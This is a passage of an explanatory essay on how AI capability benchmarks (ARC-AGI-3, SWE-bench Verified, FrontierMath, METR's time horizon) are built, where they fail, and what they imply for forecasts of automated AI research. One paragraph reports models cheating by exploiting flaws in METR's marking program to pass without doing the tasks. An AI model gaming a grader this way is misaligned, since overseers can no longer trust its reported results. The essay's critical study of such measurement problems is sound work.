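It also means that a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless. A reader of the official leaderboard in July would have concluded that Sol could not play the game that it finished under different settings. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the leaderboard. The company is reporting on its own product, and the figure would mean much less if it came from the public games. If the result holds on private games, most of the apparent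 gap between Opus 5 and Astra came from the difference in harnesses.

Researchers also disagree about what the low scores measured. ARC Prize concluded from the Duke result that models can read the game screens well enough, because Opus needed only the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception rather than planning governs the scores. I don't think ARC Prize's example settles the question, because the Duke harness let the model run computer code on its record of the game, which may have helped it perceive the screens as well as plan.

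### Cost as a second axis

ARC Prize plots every score against its cost, because a system that spends heavily on computing to solve a puzzle is not efficient. At the end of 2025, Poetiq scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $30 per puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

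Astra's best run in the adapter cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 games in the set, and its best run in the Standard harness cost about $475. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so people were much cheaper, even allowing for the games they failed. ARC Prize also prices the energy a brain uses at less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that comparison is lopsided because the price of running a model also covers chips, buildings and profit.

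In the Standard harness, Astra's runs at maximum effort cost about half as much as its runs with no reasoning. This is probably because a model that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves, and each move is another paid request. Such costs also tend to fall quickly, so a high price is a poor reason to dismiss a new capability.

### What the rise shows

Novel puzzles did not remain a barrier for AI systems. The first version of the test stayed difficult for them for five years and the second for less than two. Scores on the third rose from 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9% with the adapter, in just over five months. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%. If that run also used an adapter, it improved on September's 99.9% by 0.1 percentage points.

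Claims that such tests were out of AI's reach have proved wrong, including some of ARC Prize's own. The foundation had expected that even an AI that finished the games would need many more moves than a person. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, said that a system may know more than an educated adult and yet stay near the bottom on ARC's kind of reasoning. By September, that no longer described the leading model.

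ARC Prize was right, though, that making language models bigger would not be enough. Scores on the first version barely rose as models grew 10,000-fold, until developers found new methods. A sceptic in 2023 could fairly have said that something was missing, but would have been wrong to infer that it would stay missing for long.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back and date AGI to "about this model". ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had presented data on human players as proof that AGI had not arrived. The two positions are consistent, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If people learn even one kind of task much faster than a system does,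 that system isn't AGI. But success on one kind of task isn't enough to show that a system is AGI, so no version of ARC-AGI can ever confirm that AGI has arrived.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the more basic criticism that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 covers more than its predecessors, but ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite endings and lack the complexity of the real world. Outsiders can't tell how many similar games Astra was trained on. ARC Prize thinks such practice inflated scores on the first two versions. The private games make this practice harder but don't rule it out.

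The games come closer to Bostrom's concern than a conversation or a search query does. A player has to explore an unfamiliar system, work out how it behaves and plan a route to a result, as an intruder in a company's network does. But a network has defenders who react, and a wrong move there may raise an alarm, whereas the games change only when the player acts, and they offer an undo button. ARC Prize also lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, which is less worrying than it sounds because the original instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model only has to work out what counts as winning, so the test measures a capability rather than a propensity.

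## SWE-bench Verified and the question of what a benchmark measures

ARC Prize invented its games, so being good at them has no obvious use. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023, takes its tasks from fixes that programmers had already made to real software. It became a standard test of AI coding ability, and OpenAI also used it as one of several ways to judge whether a model could act dangerously on its own.

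### How a software fault becomes a task

On the website GitHub, programmers publish code and report faults in it. Whoever fixes a fault usually adds unit tests, small programs that check whether the fix works. SWE-bench draws on 12 projects written in the language Python. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each task works like this:

1. The model receives the original fault report and the project's code from before the fix.
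2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. The examiner runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to see whether the fault is gone.
4. The examiner also runs tests that passed both before and after, to see whether the model has broken anything else.
5. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

Marking with tests takes little effort and needs no human judge. But the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every fix that might work. In one task, a user reported that the software ignored a setting called "copy". A model could repair this fault sensibly and still fail, because the hidden test required a warning that the setting was out of use, in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

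OpenAI suspected that such tasks were making models look weaker than they were. It had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped a task if even one developer saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject good solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% overall. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

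With the best publicly available harness, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 16% of the original ones. Easier tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. Most of the tasks are small; the developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

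### Why OpenAI gave it up

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the test. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

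In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests fail any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One such task describes a single fault but tests for three, because a programmer had fixed all three at once. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

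Engineers found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks they reviewed, or 59.4%, which is 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The higher rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with, and a task that rejects correct solutions is much more likely to end up in that group. The 16.4% is a minimum, since the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks. Those tasks can't be impossible, because o3 solved them reliably, but some may have tests so lax that a half-finished repair passes, and reviewing only failures is a poor way to find such tests.

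Even the minimum is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the top score was already close to that. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

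Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months, so remembered details could account for a gain of that size. This doesn't show that the gain was spurious, because earlier leaders may have passed some of them as well.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini could do this from just a task's identification number. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so nobody can correct the published scores for memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

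### Two more audits

OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, lasted less than five months. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

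These figures are hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was lax tests, which make passing easier. That leaves 24.7% with faults that should usually make a correct solution fail, so a model without luck or inside knowledge should score no more than about 75%. The best model must have passed some of those tasks anyway. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original fixes, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly.

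FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, should be less exposed to leakage because nearly all its problems are unpublished, but some of the problems and answers contained errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch dealt with two faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, in January 2026. By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final count was 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

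The errors affected 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. If right answers to all 19 were marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, reports that the correction raised all models' scores and left their ranking largely unchanged.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while Epoch's own run the following April gave about 10%. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had changed since.

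### How each fault changes a score

Suppose a model could solve 70% of the tasks on a fair test. The table shows what it would score with one fault at a time, using made-up rates:

| Fault | Assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or answer keys that reject correct work | 16% of tasks are impossible to pass | 59% |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | A third of the model's failures pass | 80% |
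| Leakage | The model remembers the answer to half the tasks it would otherwise fail | 85% |

Impossible tasks also shrink the gaps between models. A model that could solve 90% of fair tasks would score 76%, so its lead over the model that could solve 70% would fall from 20 points to 17. Leakage can raise scores while impossible tasks lower them, so a test with both faults may give a believable total only because the errors offset each other.

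For someone deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, an overly strict test is more dangerous than leakage because it makes the model look weaker than it is. Leakage is more likely to cause a false alarm by inflating the model's score.

An answer can also leak during the test. A copy of a project may include its later history, where the model can look up the fix a human wrote. Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access to prevent this.

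Saturation hides differences between the best models. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That left only about five problems on which a stronger model could do better.

Tuning to the test can inflate scores even if no answers leak. Bean and colleagues explain that developers keep the methods that raise a popular benchmark's score, so over the years their methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind. The reviewers attribute this to leakage, but tuning could also cause such a drop.

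Even if every solution is graded correctly, a benchmark can lead to wrong conclusions when its tasks are unrepresentative. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of short repairs to 12 Python projects. A model that does well on them may or may not be able to design a large system from scratch, and better unit tests wouldn't settle that.

### Does the label fit the test?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues, was an early and influential statement of this objection. They argued that researchers were treating a few fixed datasets as measures of general ability, even though no finite set of tasks can represent everything that ability covers.

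The problem is common. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that nearly half offered no evidence of construct validity. They started with 46,114 conference papers, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with a language model, and had experts choose the final set. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused material from human exams or other existing sources, and 12% used only data that was easy to get. The review may miss tests that companies publish without peer review, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

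Researchers can also check a benchmark's label by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. If two tests both measure reasoning, their rankings should be similar, and closer to each other than to the ranking from a test of knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they later set aside eight of the benchmarks. The reasoning tests did agree with each other, but they agreed about as well with the knowledge tests. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" may therefore be two names for much the same thing, at least on these benchmarks. They could also be separate abilities that developers tend to improve together, and the analysis doesn't separate out a general ability that might raise both.

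Desai and colleagues' clearest example of a mislabeled benchmark is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

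This matters for the debate about danger because it blurs the difference between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do). Results on tests labelled "ethics" also tended to correlate with capability. A company could report that its new model is more ethical when the model is mainly better at working out the expected answer.

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those marked the same way tended to rank models more similarly than those on the same subject. The effect was strongest when another language model marked free-form answers.

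### Can benchmarks be repaired?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that auditors did find these faults, and that AI agents now make such faults much easier to find. Models also tend to rank in a similar order on independent tests, and their ranking on FrontierMath held after 42% of its problems were corrected. An imperfect test is often good enough for choosing the better of two models.

The repairs have been slow and incomplete, though. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair, and at least 16.4% of its tasks were still flawed even though three developers had checked each one. Companies had been comparing their models on it for 18 months before OpenAI reported this. A wrong answer key is hard to notice while every model fails the problem, so errors in the hardest problems may be found only once models can solve them.

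A stable ranking is also not enough to judge danger. An error that lowers every model's score by 15 points leaves the order unchanged but could keep a model's score below the level at which a company had promised to add safeguards.

### From scores to useful work

By early 2025, leading models could solve more than half of SWE-bench Verified. At that time METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied whether AI helped 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

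The two results are compatible because passing the unit tests is only part of the job. A programmer must also explain the task, check the result and make it fit the project's conventions. But 16 people working on familiar code are a small and unusual group, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used, so the 19% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for today.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a more recent benchmark in mathematics. Bloom chose 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026 from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is no answer key to leak or to get wrong. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The score is low partly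 because Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty.

It also dated quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model earlier that month, with solutions or progress on 372 major problems. The commentator thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that three manuscripts had since been withdrawn. If all 372 results held up, the success rate would be about 9%. Mathematicians still had to assess them, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT said claims about a single agent solving problems in one go should count as unverified until others could use the model.

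How often mathematicians use AI is another kind of evidence. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% in August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that increase may be because mathematicians became more willing to admit they used AI.

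## METR's time horizon, capability measured in human working time

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 3% on FrontierMath Erdős and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 don't belong on the same graph, because they cover different sets of tasks. Tests also saturate quickly, which left "nothing to draw a long-term trend line on", according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025). METR's solution was to describe every task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

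METR has about 30 staff and relies mainly on private philanthropy for funding, though AI companies give it free computing credits. Its chart of time horizons has become so influential that, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, some people say it is holding up the global stock market.

### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

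1. Collect tasks. The original suite had 170, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out a certain type of file from a list of four takes a person three seconds, converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
2. Time skilled people on them. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less influence to a few very slow attempts.
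3. Run the model on each task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve of the success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

$$P = \sigma(\beta(\ln h - \ln t))$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. This is nearly the same formula as in item response theory, but examiners usually estimate a question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers, whereas METR takes it from the human times. A model's ability therefore comes out in minutes or hours and doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

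Most benchmark scores mean little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, but anyone who has worked has some idea of what an hour's work is. The common unit also lets METR compare very different models. No single earlier benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for o3, from 2025, but METR puts their horizons at two seconds and 110 minutes. Because working time has a true zero, one horizon can meaningfully be called twice another, but this doesn't mean that one model is twice as capable. The method doesn't show that going from one minute to two takes the same gain in ability as going from one day to two.

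The horizon is also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, instead of being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

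### A worked example

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the whole curve. Setting $P$ to 80% and working in minutes gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585$$

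For a task that takes a person 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, the curve then implies

$$P = \sigma\left(0.585 \times \ln\frac{289}{1440}\right) \approx \sigma(-0.94) \approx 28\%$$

This is calculated from the two published horizons; METR did not measure it. It shows that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The model still has a better than one-in-four chance on a task five times as long as its 50% horizon, but 80% reliability requires tasks less than a tenth as long as that horizon.

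The same curve would put the 95% horizon at about two minutes and the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. Neither figure is reliable, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks for reasons that have little to do with task length. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon reliably would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new suite, Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes.

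| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
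| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The first five estimates predate a correction in March 2026. METR (2026) found that its software penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the shorter tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstated their horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

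How fast the horizon is growing depends on which models METR includes. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The January update gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for models before 2023 |
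| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A quantity that doubles every 207 days grows about 3.4 times a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17 times. Some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. Testing the same models on the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

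*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published on 20 November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is nearly 700 times GPT-4's horizon of three and a half years earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records its author's earlier guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

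### How solid are the long horizons?

METR's estimates are least certain for the strongest models, which matter most for the debate about danger. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of its researchers wrote in a note (METR, 2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little indication of where its ability ended. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

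The enlarged suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR compared such estimates with actual times on other tasks, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 16 hours could easily take four. The longest tasks on such a list are also likely to include more overestimates than underestimates. METR's rough attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to under eight, though METR couldn't rule out a much larger or smaller effect.

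A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to a little over seven, mainly because it did very well on some public problems in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The same was true of shorter horizons in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in that range and that their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

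A model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, including the few it had failed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The measure is therefore not reliable enough for comparing two models with similar scores.

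METR's main reply is that the trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. This argument is strong for the period up to 2025, when the suite still had plenty of tasks that the best models failed. It is weaker for the latest growth rate, because the shortage of long tasks affects the newest models far more than GPT-4.

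A newer problem is that models can sometimes cheat, exploiting a flaw in the marking program to pass without doing the task. METR looks for such attempts with language models and keyword searches, and people check the suspicious ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and called none of these figures robust. A cheat doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may make the horizon too short, and counting it as a success may make it too long. Cheating is also evidence of a propensity, which a capability test isn't designed to measure and whose effect is hard to remove from the results.

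### Whose hours are they?

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to measuring capability in human time. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care put into the tasks but calls the premise flawed, partly because it treats the time a person needs as a measure of how hard a task is. Some tasks that are slow for people are indeed easy for machines. A person may need ten minutes to multiply two long numbers, which a calculator does almost instantly. But on METR's original suite, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates, so it is a useful guide to difficulty for these tasks, though not for every task.

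A more serious difficulty is that different people take very different amounts of time to do the same task. When METR had outside contractors fix real issues in one of its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR itself therefore says that a one-hour horizon is closer to an hour of a new freelancer's work than to an hour of an experienced employee's.

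Critics also disagree about which way the human comparison is biased. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and unrepresentative sample of people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fairly objects that METR holds models to a fixed success rate and ignores how often people fail. When METR applied its method to its human testers, who had up to eight hours per task, it got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. METR considers this artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. If that figure were accurate, models would have overtaken the testers during 2025.

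### Tidy tasks and judgement

Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their tasks are easier than real work. A program can mark every task, so success must be clearly defined. The tasks involve no other agents to negotiate or compete with, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. Few of these conditions hold in burglary, war or starting a company.

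To see how much this matters, the team scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the tidier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

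METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One explanation is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for a year whether a research idea was good.

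METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on a person or on an AI would produce the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% of extra speed took human contributors about $2,500 worth of work. Six models started from an entry that people had already improved about 77 times, and could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5% in speed, and the models ran out of useful ideas early. The cost estimate is very uncertain and the test covers only one problem, but that problem is real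 AI research.

### From the horizon to automated AI research

The horizon became part of the debate about existential risk because it bears on Good's intelligence explosion. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments. If models can do this work for weeks at a time, companies could run thousands of copies and speed up the research that produces the next model. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours.

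They also estimated when the time horizon might reach one month of work, or 167 hours, a level at which they could not rule out AI being able to do catastrophic harm. Their central estimate was mid-2029. Going from a working week to a month takes about two doublings, which is about seven months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 14 months at the original rate. If the latest estimate is right, the horizon would reach a month in 2027 or early 2028.

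The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's measure in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The group has called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *METR time horizons*, a forum post, reasoned more directly from the trend, taking roughly tenfold annual growth as a sign that AGI might be three years away. Second Thoughts believed that readers who drew such conclusions had misunderstood the original study, which it saw as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

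One difficulty in forecasting AGI from the chart is that an AGI would have an infinite horizon. If a system can do everything that human experts can at the required success rate, no task is too long for it. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so forecasters must either treat some finite horizon as good enough or assume that the growth rate will increase.

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, offers some evidence that AI progress has sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than on the time horizon. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of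 AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reads the result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and fears full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI without human help, within a year. That goes well beyond the finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little research on its own. The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

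### The sceptics' case

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He is right on all three points. METR replies that its 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as its 50% ones, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. This answers the charge that progress is an illusion, but not that the models are still unreliable.

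Naam, a technology writer, has stronger evidence because it comes from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own researchers' tasks. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Much of that gap may come from METR's use of freelancers' hours. If experts familiar with a project are ten times faster than freelancers, a factor of three or four remains, which messiness could explain. The gap also matters less for forecasting than it seems to. At one doubling every 3.6 months, even a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by only about 18 months. Kwa and colleagues make the same point with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Halving its horizon would delay the one-month mark by only 0.6 years,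 but halving the speed of growth would delay it by 4.8 years. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's real-world horizon is also growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

Whether he is right depends on the success rate. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last two are rough estimates from fitting METR's curve to those figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

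| OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures rely on extending it far below the length of the shortest task in the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved. Still, AI Futures and Naam could both be partly right if models are succeeding at longer and longer research tasks but remain unreliable on short ones.

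A 50% success rate may be enough for research whose results a program can check, because a company can run the model again and keep the attempt that worked. Retrying helps less when a model fails the same task every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of tasks near its horizon, or when a person has to find the mistakes. Retrying may not help an attacker at all if the first failed attempt alerts the defenders.

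## One score or many: combining tests of different abilities

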